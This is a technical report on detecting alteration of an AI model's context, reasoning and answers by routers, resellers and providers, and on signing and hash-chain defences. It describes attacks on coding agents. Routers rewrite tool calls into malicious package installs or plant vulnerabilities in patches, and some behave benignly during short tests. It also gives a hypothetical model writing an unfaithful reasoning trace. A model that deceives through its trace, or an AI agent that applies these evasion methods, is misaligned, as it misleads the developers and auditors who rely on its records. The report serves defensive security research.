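# Verifying that a deployed AI model's context and reasoning were not altered

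## What can be altered between a user and a model, and by whom

Most people who use a large language model do not run it themselves. The organisation that runs it, called the provider, keeps it on its own servers, and other software reaches it over the network through an application programming interface (API). Several more programs often sit between the user and the model. Each of them can read what passes through, and most can change it. The user sees only what they typed and the reply they received, so they have to trust that nothing was improperly altered in between.

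Verification means giving the user or an auditor a way to detect changes to three things: the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers; the reasoning trace, which is the text it generates while working towards an answer; and the answer itself. An auditor is a third party, such as a regulator or a contracted firm, that checks records or systems it does not run. The methods come from older fields (cryptography, secure record-keeping, trusted hardware, statistics), but few people have yet worked on applying them to language models. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 120 studies on the security of hosted models and found only seven on service integrity, which is roughly whether customers get the model and the bill that their contract promised. The collection has fewer studies from 2025 and 2026, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

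### The path of one request

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build, the agent sends the model much more than that request. The agent is a program that calls a model in a loop and can edit files and run commands. It is also the client, the software that sends requests on the user's behalf. Before the developer's message, it adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer often never sees, and a list of tool definitions describing the actions the model can request, such as reading a file or running a shell command. It also includes source files and earlier messages. If the agent is a product built on another company's model, with its own instructions and interface, it is also a wrapper.

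The request may then go to an API router, one kind of intermediary. Developers use routers to manage keys, switch between models, cut costs and fall back on a second provider when the first is down (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, 2026). Others want to get around regional restrictions, according to *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The same paper found that, of 25 popular agents and chat front ends where a custom endpoint made sense, 23 left room for a router by accepting such an endpoint or letting users supply their own credentials. For each request, according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the router authenticates the caller, picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the response as it streams back, and records the usage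 for billing. Throughout, it holds the whole exchange in plain text.

The provider's gateway checks the credential and applies limits. The provider may also add settings and instructions before the model runs. A reasoning model then writes a reasoning trace. Many providers hide this trace from the user and return a reasoning summary, a shorter text that another model writes from the trace. Customers still pay for the hidden trace. Zhou and colleagues note that hidden tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) often outnumber the answer's tokens by more than ten to one.

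The summary returns along the same route, together with an answer for the developer to read and a tool call, such as a command to install the JavaScript package lodash. The agent runs the command with the developer's authority, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the next request. A single bug fix can take many such rounds.

### Six alterations

*Added instructions* are words in the context that the user neither wrote nor saw. The term covers legitimate additions, such as an ordinary system prompt, as well as hostile ones. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signing API responses, describes everyday middleware that fills in defaults, rewrites prompts and injects policy text.

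*Edited context* means that something already in the conversation, such as an earlier message, a source file, test output, or the model's reasoning from a previous turn, has changed or is missing. The model then responds to a conversation that differs from the one that took place.

*Model substitution* is serving a different, smaller or lower-precision model than the one advertised. This is harder to pin down than it sounds, because one and the same model gives slightly different results on different hardware, or when the server processes it alongside other requests. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the matter by probability distributions. Let M be the model in the contract and S whatever actually serves the requests. For a request x, M(x) and S(x) are the distributions over complete generated sequences, hidden reasoning included. The service keeps its promise if

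D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε for every x in the workload,

where D is a distance that the two sides have agreed on and ε leaves room for harmless numerical noise. A second condition requires the bill to match the tokens that the service really consumed. A customer who sees only individual outputs can check neither.

*Reduced or replaced reasoning* means that the model gets less room to reason than the user chose or paid for, or that someone replaces the reasoning text before it reaches the reader. A reasoning summary is a replacement that the provider discloses. Padding the trace with hidden tokens also breaks the condition above, even though it makes the trace longer.

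*Rewritten output* is a model response that is changed after the model produces it. In the failing build, the command to install lodash becomes a command to install a malicious package with a nearly identical name. The substitute has the right format, and the client never receives the original. Luo and colleagues describe a less noticeable version, in which a developer asks for a security fix, the model returns a correct patch, and the relay changes one edit so that the patch contains a vulnerability. The public tests pass because they check function, not security, and the agent reports a verified fix.

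*A record edited afterwards* concerns the log, not the live exchange. If the fix later breaks something important, someone may have to establish what the developer asked and what the model answered. Every party with a log can change or delete entries in its own copy, or show only the convenient ones.

Three of these alterations affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the spring of 2026, and none was an attack. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a wave of complaints to them. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the agent sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. On March 26, it shipped an optimisation that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, leaving the agent with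 less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words", with a looser limit on final answers. One evaluation later showed that this instruction reduced performance by 3%. Anthropic had undone all three changes by April 20.

The product announced the lower effort setting in a dialog. When reasoning was lost, however, users noticed forgetfulness and odd tool choices but could not see the cause, and Anthropic itself needed more than a week to find and confirm it. All three changes were in the product and did not affect the API, so a signature on the API's responses would have remained valid throughout.

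Reduced reasoning has become hard even to define for some models. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the head of Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a fixed reasoning budget with "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets how much reasoning each task gets. The user then has no number to compare against. A short trace could result from the model's own choice, the client's setting or the provider reducing reasoning to save compute.

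### Five parties

The intermediary, wrapper, provider and client get their powers from their roles in the exchange. An outside attacker has no role and at most controls the network that carries the exchange. The table holds as long as the encryption between neighbouring parties works and nobody has broken into anyone else's machines. An attacker who takes over a router gains every power in the intermediary's column.

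| Alteration | Outside attacker | Intermediary | Wrapper | Provider | Client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Only by planting text in a page or file that the agent reads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edited context | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model substitution | No | Yes, by forwarding to another model | Yes, by requesting another model | Yes | Yes, by requesting another model |
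| Reduced or replaced reasoning | No | Effort setting and any reasoning text returned | Effort setting and any reasoning text returned | Yes, including the hidden trace | Effort setting and any reasoning text returned |
| Rewritten output | No | Yes | Yes, before display | Yes | Yes, before display or execution |
| Record edited afterwards | No | Its own logs | Its own logs | Its own logs | Its own logs |

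An outside attacker's only option is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that an agent might read. The page or document reaches the model exactly as its author wrote it, so strictly speaking nothing has been altered, and every integrity check passes.

The client belongs on this list even though it works for the user, because bugs and product decisions can make it act against the user's wishes, as with Claude Code, and because someone other than the user sometimes needs assurance that nothing was altered. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach et al., 2025) studies agents that trade or make decisions in public while running on somebody else's computer. The host of such an agent can swap its model, tamper with its inputs, invent or suppress its outputs, and publish only the flattering ones. The paper reports that some developers have impersonated their own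 agents for financial gain. A client can also mislead the provider, because it usually sends the conversation history back with each turn and can edit that history first.

One organisation can hold several of these positions. Anthropic provides Claude and also makes Claude Code. A company that resells access under its own brand is both an intermediary and a wrapper.

### The basic tools

Nearly every cryptographic check on this path uses some mixture of five devices.

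A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from data of any length. Changing even one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a tag computed from a message and a secret key that sender and receiver share, so anyone who can check the tag can also make one. A digital signature is made with the signer's private key, and the matching public key, which anyone may have, can only check it. A nonce is a value, usually random, that its sender uses only once so that nobody can pass off an old response as the reply to a new request. A commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes some data at one time so that any later change can be detected.

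In Guan's design, the client puts a nonce in its request. The receipt issuer hashes the request together with the nonce as a commitment to what the client asked. It then hashes the response and signs the two hashes as a pair. The client recomputes both hashes from its own copies and checks the signature. If anyone changed the request or the response on the way, the hashes will not match.

Both sides have to hash exactly the same bytes, which is difficult because well-behaved software routinely changes messages. It reorders header fields, converts capitals to lower case, and adds a line to record that the message passed through. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), the internet standard for signing web messages, calls it impractical to define strictly which changes are safe, since different parts of a message matter to different applications. The standard lets the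 signer choose what the signature covers, and anyone on the path can change the rest without invalidating the signature.

### What TLS protects

TLS (Transport Layer Security) already provides strong encryption for web traffic. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the server proves its identity, normally with a digital signature, and the two sides derive keys that only they know. They then use those keys to encrypt and authenticate all the data they exchange. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, gives the aim as a secure channel between "two communicating peers". Even an attacker with complete control of the network should be unable to read the data or change it without detection.

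In the case of the developer with the failing build, the agent has a TLS connection to the router, and the router has a separate one to the provider. Backman and colleagues state that TLS guarantees integrity over a single connection, but not from end to end across a path made of several. The router decrypts everything that passes between its two connections, and Xie and colleagues point out that the agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute.

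A router between a user's agent and a model provider can alter traffic without breaking a cipher or forging a certificate. According to Luo and colleagues, the user lets the router read the traffic so that it can do its job, and this access also lets it alter the traffic. Encrypting everything from agent to provider would prevent this, but would also hide the fields the router needs for routing. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found nine of 428 routers injecting malicious code and reported that, as of April 2026, no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between client and model. Connecting directly to the provider removes the router, but TLS protects the request only until the provider's servers decrypt it, so it cannot prevent later changes to the context or the model.

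TLS also gives the user no proof to show anyone else. The server signs during the handshake, but the messages that follow are protected by shared keys, which either side can use to produce valid data. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram et al., 2019) points out that a client can therefore forge an entire session. A developer who saved every encrypted byte along with the keys still could not prove to a court or an auditor what the model answered, because she could have forged the whole record. Screenshots are even easier to fake. The provider can forge records too, so if its log and the developer's disagree, TLS cannot establish which is right.

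Zhang and colleagues prevent the client from forging session data by including a third party in the handshake, which binds the client to the data before it is able to forge any. Grigor and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. A notary takes part in the encrypted connection without seeing its contents and afterwards signs a commitment to the transcript. The server needs no modification. This proves that a particular server sent particular bytes. If that server belongs to a router, the proof covers what the router sent, which may differ from what the model wrote.

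### Integrity, confidentiality, truth and faithfulness

Integrity means that the material is unchanged. People easily read more into it.

Confidentiality is separate from integrity. A router that copies the developer's passwords but forwards every byte unchanged violates confidentiality and leaves integrity intact, and signatures don't prevent this. Conversely, a signed transcript on a public website has integrity but no confidentiality.

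Signatures also do not show that a model's output is correct. If the model writes a bad patch, a perfect chain of signatures shows only that the patch was not altered on its way to the user. Guan notes that a signed response does not prove that the output is true, that no hidden prompt exists, or that a particular set of model weights produced the answer.

Faithfulness, the property most easily confused with integrity, is whether the reasoning trace reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Suppose a comment in one of the source files gives away the fix for the build. The model takes the fix from the comment but writes a trace that derives it step by step from the error message. The provider stores, signs and delivers this trace unaltered. An auditor can confirm that the model generated this exact text and still be misled about how it found the fix. Checking the bytes can't reveal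 the problem, because the model itself wrote the misleading trace. However, anyone who wants to study faithfulness, or to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent, first needs to know that the trace is the one the model produced.

### Whom the user must trust

Each check covers some parties but not others, so every mechanism has to be assessed by whom the user must trust for it to work. A signature requires trusting the signer. If the provider signs the command to install lodash, a router can't change the package name without being detected. But the signature doesn't protect against a provider that swapped the model before signing, or against the router if the router does the signing. Guan accepts as unavoidable that a receipt from a dishonest issuer proves only that this issuer signed it.

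Other mechanisms require trust in different things. In the comparison by Grigor and colleagues, a notarised connection requires trust in the notary and the remote server. Trusted hardware can attest to the software it is running, but it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Having several machines repeat a computation works if most of them are honest. A cryptographic proof of the computation requires trust in little beyond the mathematics, but it increases the work by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

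Zhou and colleagues examined 20 defences against a dishonest or prying provider or intermediary, and customers could adopt only six of them without the provider's help. Five of the six disguise what the customer sends. The sixth compares samples of the API's answers with samples from a reference copy of the model, and it is the only one of the 20 that lets a customer acting alone check what the service is running. It requires the model's weights to be public, and most of the leading commercial models' weights are not.

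## Measured tampering by routers, relays and resellers

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes a test by Liu and colleagues of how often routers alter traffic. They bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. For each router, the researchers opened an account and connected a coding agent running in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious commands can do no damage. They gave the agent tasks that lead a model to request shell commands, package installations and file changes, then ran every returned tool call in the sandbox and checked for unexpected network connections, files and processes. A second agent classified suspicious cases as benign rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

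The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. One paid router and eight free ones did so. The researchers also planted canary credentials, Amazon cloud keys that exist only to reveal anyone who uses them. Someone used keys that had passed through 17 of the free routers. Another free router leaked the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet worth under $50, and someone drained the wallet. Only the nine routers that injected code count as tampering, because stealing a key breaches confidentiality, not integrity.

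Routers often forward requests to other routers, and the user configures only the first. In a separate experiment, the researchers set up weakly protected relays as decoys on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses, and strangers built them into working relay chains. The decoys' traffic came to about two billion tokens and included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 398 projects or machines. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a command rewritten by a relay would have run immediately.

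### Routers that behave well during tests

Two of the nine routers that injected code hid what they were doing. One injected code only after the first 50 requests, so a ten-request test would have missed it. The other did so only when the agent was running commands without approval on a Rust or Go project, so no number of requests from a Python project would have exposed it. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* quotes Liu and colleagues' conclusion that "no fixed-length client test can guarantee that the router is benign". Nine is therefore a minimum, since the tests would have missed any router that injected code only under conditions that never came up.

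Sampling more responses doesn't rule out tampering that happens only under certain conditions. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, screened 3,332 responses to code and setup requests from 20 relays and found no confirmed injections. If every response had the same independent chance of being malicious, that result would put the rate below 0.09% with 95% confidence. That assumption fails if a router waits for a trigger. Wu and colleagues sent standalone requests and ran none of the returned commands, so a router that targets only unsupervised Rust sessions would have produced no injections in their test and could still have tampered with every such session elsewhere. They accept that their result is compatible with the attacks that Liu and colleagues found.

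The client can instead inspect every tool call before running it. Liu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on synthetic attacks. A filter that allowed only listed download sites and packages blocked every plain injection and wrongly stopped 1.0% of harmless commands, but it failed every time the attacker hosted the malicious code on a listed site. Software that scored tool calls for unusual features flagged 89.0% of plain injections and about half of the evasive ones. Both methods rely on how a command looks, because the client doesn't have the original to compare it with.

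### Shadow APIs in published research

Academic researchers also buy access from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call a reseller a shadow API if it gets around regional limits, sells access on its own credentials and does not document where it sends requests. They first examined code published alongside papers at two 2024 conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that called a language model's API used a shadow API. They then traced the addresses of those shadow APIs to other repositories and found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

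Between September and December 2025, the study compared three popular shadow APIs with the official APIs, testing eight models on each. The largest gap was in medicine. On MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through the shadow APIs. The worst of the three scored 47.21 percentage points below the official API.

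They also compared each endpoint's answers with the response patterns, or fingerprints, of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) failed this identity check. At two of the services, the model offered as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In trials where the researchers knew which model was answering, the method wrongly flagged endpoints that were serving the advertised model 3% of the time, so false alarms would account for perhaps one of the eleven. Four of the eleven do not look like downgrades, because the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini.

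The two headline figures describe different problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three services, including the one with the 47-point loss, the worst measured. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced, which an identity check would miss. They couldn't confirm this from outside the services.

Shadow APIs can distort safety research too. Under one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on the official API and about 0.67 on the shadow APIs. A study run through one of these resellers would have made Gemini look safer than it is on the official API.

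### Reasoning effort, lost context and extra tokens

In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested directly for altered reasoning, on other services and newer models. They sent a relay each puzzle twice, once at the effort level the user pays for and once at a lower level, in random order. If the relay treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one. The relay passes only if the answer at the paid level is better often enough that a relay ignoring the setting would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

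They ran 89 such audits on seven commercial relays, and 69 passed. Six of the seven relays failed at least once. Nine failures pointed to less reasoning than the customer had ordered and eleven to more. A relay that charges a markup per token earns more from extra reasoning, and one relay charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as another that respected the setting. A failed audit does not prove cheating, because the difference between effort levels drifts even on an unaltered connection. For Gemini 3 Flash, it ranged from 7 to 26 points across four dates. But drift is unlikely to explain four of the nine apparent downgrades, because in those cases both answers were nearly always wrong and arrived within two or three seconds.

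In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways for lost context with a scripted 25-turn conversation. They gave the model an identity and a user preference, changed the preference midway, filled the remaining turns with unrelated talk, and asked for both facts at the end. They found degraded memory, along with silent model substitution and charges that departed from the published prices. A gateway that drops early turns to save tokens will make the model forget, but a weaker substitute model might also forget, so poor recall alone doesn't show that a gateway cut the conversation.

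Wu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and checked permissions and bills as well as answers. Some of their requests declared a dummy tool and forbade its use. Four relays returned calls to it anyway, 30 in all, 24 of them from a single relay. The official APIs returned none, and neither did any relay in a second round 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. On one question, the official API counted 36 tokens and three relays counted about 4,400. Either a hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain the surplus, and the customer cannot tell which. Wu and colleagues could match a surplus this large to an account balance at only one relay, and that relay charged the customer for it.

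Results can also go out of date quickly. By the second round, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had changed status on a test of factual answers. One relay that charged the official price matched the official API in the first round but fell 25 points behind it in the second. The relay sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. It may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model.

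Paying more gives little protection. In the first round, Wu and colleagues found that answers differed from the official ones at seven of ten cheap relays and two of ten that charged the official price or more. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no relation between price and lost accuracy, and concluded that price is not even a weak signal of quality. Their sample of 24 endpoints at three services is too small to support that conclusion, and cheap relays may well be riskier. But one of the endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B was sold as GPT-5 at the full official price.

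### The damage from one changed field

Luo and colleagues measured how much harm a relay could do by changing a single field of the model's response. They ran the relay themselves, so they did not measure how often real relays do this.

Their main test used real bugs in Django, a Python web framework, from the SWE-bench benchmark. Each bug came with public tests, the kind a developer relies on, and the researchers added a hidden security check. They made 60 runs with five models on the 12 of 18 bugs that allowed a suitable edit. The patch failed the security check in 69.0% of tampered runs, compared with 10.5% of untampered ones. It passed the public tests in 51.7% of tampered runs, compared with roughly 60% of untampered ones. At most about half of the tampered runs can therefore have both passed the public tests and failed the security check. On APPS, a larger collection of programming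 problems, Luo and colleagues reported how often the two coincided. The weakened behaviour appeared in 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests and in none of the untampered solutions.

The public tests missed the weakness because they checked only whether the code worked. The list of code changes also looked ordinary, and the log recorded the altered patch as the model's work. To spot the edit, a developer would have needed either a test for that particular weakness or the model's original response. Luo and colleagues' signing scheme did detect the edit before the agent acted.

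The problem extends beyond code. On the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, changing one field redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks on average, ranging from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5. Direct prompt injection succeeded in 42.6% of tasks, but Luo and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison, because an injected prompt works only if the model follows it, whereas a relay can edit the response after the model has finished.

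### Rewriting that customers want

Gateways also change messages for good reasons. They translate between providers' formats, fill in missing settings, and may remove personal data before a prompt leaves a company's network. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes one such change by LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies can run themselves. In May 2026, Claude Code began placing system messages in the middle of conversations. Older Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models, rejected requests that contained them. On July 4, LiteLLM released a version that moved every system message into a separate field at the top of the request.

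The errors stopped and the answers remained correct, but costs rose. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for the opening of a request if it matches the opening of an earlier request, and each newly moved message changed that opening. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of input that qualified for the discount fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. On July 10, LiteLLM restricted the change to the older models that needed it. A second Bedrock interface accepts system messages only at the top, so LiteLLM still has to move them for that interface.

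A check that compared every byte would flag all of these requests, as well as routine reformatting, and people would soon switch it off. A check that ignored all small changes would be no better, because it would miss the replacement of lodash with a malicious package of nearly the same name, which alters fewer characters than LiteLLM's well-meant patch did.

The amount of text changed is thus a poor test compared with what the user agreed to. Zhang, Zhang and Liu point out that some gateways state in their documentation that they lower the two highest reasoning settings to "high". A customer who hasn't read this may not realise they are getting less reasoning than they requested. Wu and colleagues likewise do not treat a departure from the official API as a breach in itself, since a relay's terms may disclose a wrapper or a fallback model. The calls to the forbidden tool are clearer evidence,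 because the request itself prohibited the tool. An automatic check also needs explicit rules for which fields may change and which must arrive exactly as the model or the user wrote them.

### Cheap resellers and ordinary routers

The samples behind these rates do not represent every commercial router. Liu and colleagues drew mostly on Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates account for most of their free routers. They did not test enterprise services or well-known routers such as OpenRouter. The definition used by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues excludes OpenRouter because it discloses where it sends requests. Both studies therefore omit a heavily used service. *KeyPooling* (2026) puts OpenRouter's share of all language model tokens worldwide at about 2% in May 2026.

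These figures also count services, not requests. A free relay with a dozen users counts the same as one with a million, so nine in 428 routers does not mean that 2% of requests are at risk. The paid sample is also very small. Even if Liu and colleagues had picked their 28 paid routers at random, finding one that injected code would be compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 18%.

Ordinary businesses are more likely to use services like the ten gateways that Lin and colleagues tested and the ten relays in Wu and colleagues' sample that charged at least the official price. Neither sample is random, and Wu and colleagues left out services that require enterprise registration. The problems found in these services were inconsistent answers, lost context and doubtful bills. The evidence that mainstream commercial routers provide poor or misdescribed service is therefore considerably stronger than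 the evidence that they inject commands.

Reputable software can also be compromised. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, where it had access to every request and response on affected systems. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes this to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* attributes it to a stolen publishing credential. Either way, companies running an affected version on their own machines were as exposed as customers of a malicious reseller.

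## Signing requests and responses from end to end

If a provider signed each response before sending it, an agent could check the signature and reject any response a router had changed. But routers also make harmless changes, and a signature over the exact bytes fails on those too. When Luo and colleagues tried such a signature, the check rejected legitimate traffic if even a single field had moved.

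Most model APIs use JSON, a text format made of named fields. Two JSON messages can mean the same thing but differ in spacing, field order or how a number is written (1 or 1.0), and any of these differences changes the hash. Both sides can avoid this by canonicalising each message, which means converting it to one standard form before hashing it. AEX, Guan's signing proposal, uses an existing standard for this, so both messages produce the same hash.

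The standard form must also keep different messages distinct. EigenAI, a hosted model service, signs every response. EigenCloud's *Verify Signature* explains that the signature covers a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined with no separators. If a user asks "Should I sell?" and the model answers "No. Wait for June.", the same signature also fits a prompt of "Should I sell?No. " with the answer "Wait for June." The user would know which prompt they sent, but an auditor who has only the receipt can't tell where the prompt ended. AEX avoids this by hashing the request and the response separately.

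### Signing the whole message or only the actions

AEX signs the complete response. Luo and colleagues' scheme, sign-c, signs only what they call the execution contract: the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, a field that records why the model stopped. A gateway on the provider's side signs

b = (session, turn, H(κ(request)), H(κ(response))),

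where H is a hash function and κ reduces a message to its execution contract. A small program beside the agent, called a shim, recomputes b from what arrived and lets the agent run nothing unless the two match. The shim also signs outgoing requests, which the gateway checks in the same way.

Either scheme would catch a router that swaps lodash for a malicious package in a tool call. But sign-c leaves the model's prose unsigned, so a router could still insert an instruction for the developer to run a command by hand, or a claim that a dangerous patch is safe. Some agents run code they find in the prose, and they would need a contract extended to cover it. The contract doesn't cover token counts either, so a router can inflate the bill.

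The model's name is also unsigned. Luo and colleagues expect a key mismatch to reveal when a router switches models. That works if the substitute comes from another company, but their scheme requires only one key pair per provider, and a provider with one key would use it to sign tool calls from both its cheapest model and its best. It is also unclear how well sign-c's signature protects the user's own words, since the paper defines the contract by tool calls and a finish reason, and a user's first message has neither. An optional layer encrypts and authenticates the message body, which should also reveal edits to the prose, but a router that has to read or convert the body can't work with that layer on.

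AEX has the opposite weakness, because a router that converts a response from one provider's format to another's breaks the signature even if the meaning is the same. Luo and colleagues measured the trade-off between tolerating reformatting and catching tampering on 439 pairs of original and tampered responses. Extending the signature to the prose made it reject every response that a relay had reformatted, and shrinking it until it no longer covered the tool call made it miss all the tampering.

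### Binding the request

An AEX client asks for a receipt by adding a field called "attestation" to its request, with the nonce and a binding mode. The request commitment is a hash of the binding mode, the fields the mode selects, and the nonce. If a router changes a selected field, the commitment in the receipt differs from the client's own, and the client reports a request mismatch.

Guan defines three binding modes. "Full" covers every field. "Exclude" covers every field except those the client names, such as a tracking number that a company gateway adds. "Include" covers only the fields the client names. A router can't switch to a looser mode in transit, because the client includes the mode in the hash.

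In the "include" mode, the commitment also records which of the named fields were absent. If an agent names "tools" but sends none, a router that adds a tool changes the hash. A router can still add any field the agent didn't name without changing the hash. Relays have delivered less reasoning than customers ordered, so an agent in this mode should name the reasoning effort setting, even when leaving it at the default, to catch a router that sets it to low.

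### A response in three chunks

Providers usually stream a response, sending it in small chunks as the model writes. A separate signature on each chunk would expose an altered chunk but not a missing one. AEX therefore links the chunks in a hash chain:

h_i = H(i ‖ chunk_i)

chain_0 = H(r ‖ e)

chain_i = H(chain_(i−1) ‖ h_i)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The value r is the request commitment, and e is the commitment to the request the provider ran. The two are equal unless somebody declared a change. AEX also puts a fixed label in front of most of this data so that nobody can pass off one kind of hash as another. After the last chunk, the provider signs the final chain value and the number of chunks.

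Suppose the model's command arrives in three chunks. Chunk 1 contains "npm install", chunk 2 contains "lodash", and chunk 3 contains the finish reason and the signed receipt, which covers chain_3 and a count of three.

| What the router does | What the verifier computes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards everything | The signed chain_3 | Complete and verified |
| Changes chunk 2 to a lookalike package | A different h_2, so a different chain_2 and chain_3 | Tampered |
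| Drops chunk 2 | Two links instead of three, with chunk 3 hashed as number 2 | Tampered |
| Swaps chunks 1 and 2 | Three links, but two chunks hashed under the wrong numbers | Tampered |
| Cuts the stream after chunk 2 | The correct chain_2, with no receipt to compare it with | Truncated |

The verifier reports truncation as a separate verdict because it can't distinguish a dropped connection from an attacker cutting the stream. The provider can sign checkpoints during the stream so that the verifier can still check the part that arrived before an interruption. With a checkpoint after chunk 1, the verifier knows that "npm install" is genuine even if nothing else arrives.

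The chain starts from the request commitment, so a router can't attach a genuine response to the wrong request. Otherwise, the router could send the model its own request, get back a signed command that deletes files, and pass it to the developer as the answer to theirs.

The verifier can confirm most of this only when the stream ends. Until the receipt or a checkpoint arrives, any command an agent runs and any text the user sees are unverified.

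A router can also influence which response the client receives without altering any message. *Feature suggestion*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a hacked proxy that forwards one request several times and passes on whichever response suits the attacker best. Each response would carry a valid signature. The thread proposes that the client put a unique identifier in each request and that the provider refuse any identifier it has already seen. AEX includes the necessary nonce but doesn't require the provider to refuse repeats, and the client can't detect them because it sees only one response.

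### Rewriting with permission

AEX lets a named intermediary sign a receipt for a change that the customer wants, such as the removal of personal data from prompts. The receipt contains hashes of the request before and after the change and the name of the rule the intermediary applied. If several intermediaries make changes, each one's "before" hash must equal the previous one's "after" hash. The chain must start at the client's commitment and finish at the request the provider ran, and the client must trust every signer in the chain. Similar receipts cover changes to the response, but they apply only to complete responses, so the client can't verify any of the text until the response is complete.

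These receipts show who changed something and under which rule, but not whether the change was correct, because the client may see only hashes of the altered versions. If LiteLLM had issued them in July, its customers would have known that a new rewrite had begun, but not that it would double or triple their spending.

*VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also checks the content of the rewrite. The router commits in advance to a private bank of text that it may add, such as hidden instructions, and an independent auditor reviews and endorses the bank. With each response, the router sends a zero-knowledge proof that the client's messages are intact and that every addition came from the bank. The client can verify this without learning anything else. Another proof shows that the router's own rules allowed the model it chose. The provider's signature, which took 3.84 milliseconds on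 average, connects the response to the rewritten request.

The proofs are much slower than the signature. On average, a rewriting proof took 4.24 seconds and a model-selection proof 21.92 seconds. Much of the proving evidently happens while the model is working, since the total delay rose by only 4.08 seconds per turn, or 0.11 seconds when the router chose a model once and kept it for the whole conversation. The scheme assumes that providers are honest and don't collude with the router. If a provider did collude, the router could send it a different request from the one it proved, and the provider could sign as if it had received the right one.

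### Stripped signatures

In a downgrade attack, a router that can't forge a provider's signature deletes it instead. If the client treats signatures as optional, the response then looks like one from a provider that never signs. The open-source library *llm_sign* has a mode that accepts both signed and unsigned responses and reports whether a signature was present. An application that uses this mode and ignores the report has no protection against this attack.

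AEX has a "required" flag, which instructs the service to return an error if it can't sign. This stops an honest service from silently skipping the signature. But the flag passes through the router, which can delete it along with the rest of the attestation field. To protect against a hostile router, the client itself must refuse unsigned responses.

The client also has to decide which signers to trust, because a router can sign with its own key. One rule Guan suggests is to accept a signer whose address matches the API's. If the client connects to a router, that address is the router's, so the rule would accept the router's signature instead of the provider's. Such a client needs a list of trusted signers that names the provider.

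In sign-c, the shim is set up before any traffic flows. For each route, it stores a record that responses must be signed and the key to check them with, which is called pinning. The shim then treats a missing signature the same way as a false one. The router can still block all traffic, but the user will notice.

Pinning works only if the shim receives the provider's genuine key. If the shim can reach the provider directly, it fetches the key from the provider's own domain. If all its traffic must pass through the router, the key ships in the shim's installation package, much as browsers ship with a list of sites they contact only over encrypted connections. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this fails if the relay's operator also distributes the client software, because the operator can then include a false key.

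### Overhead and false alarms

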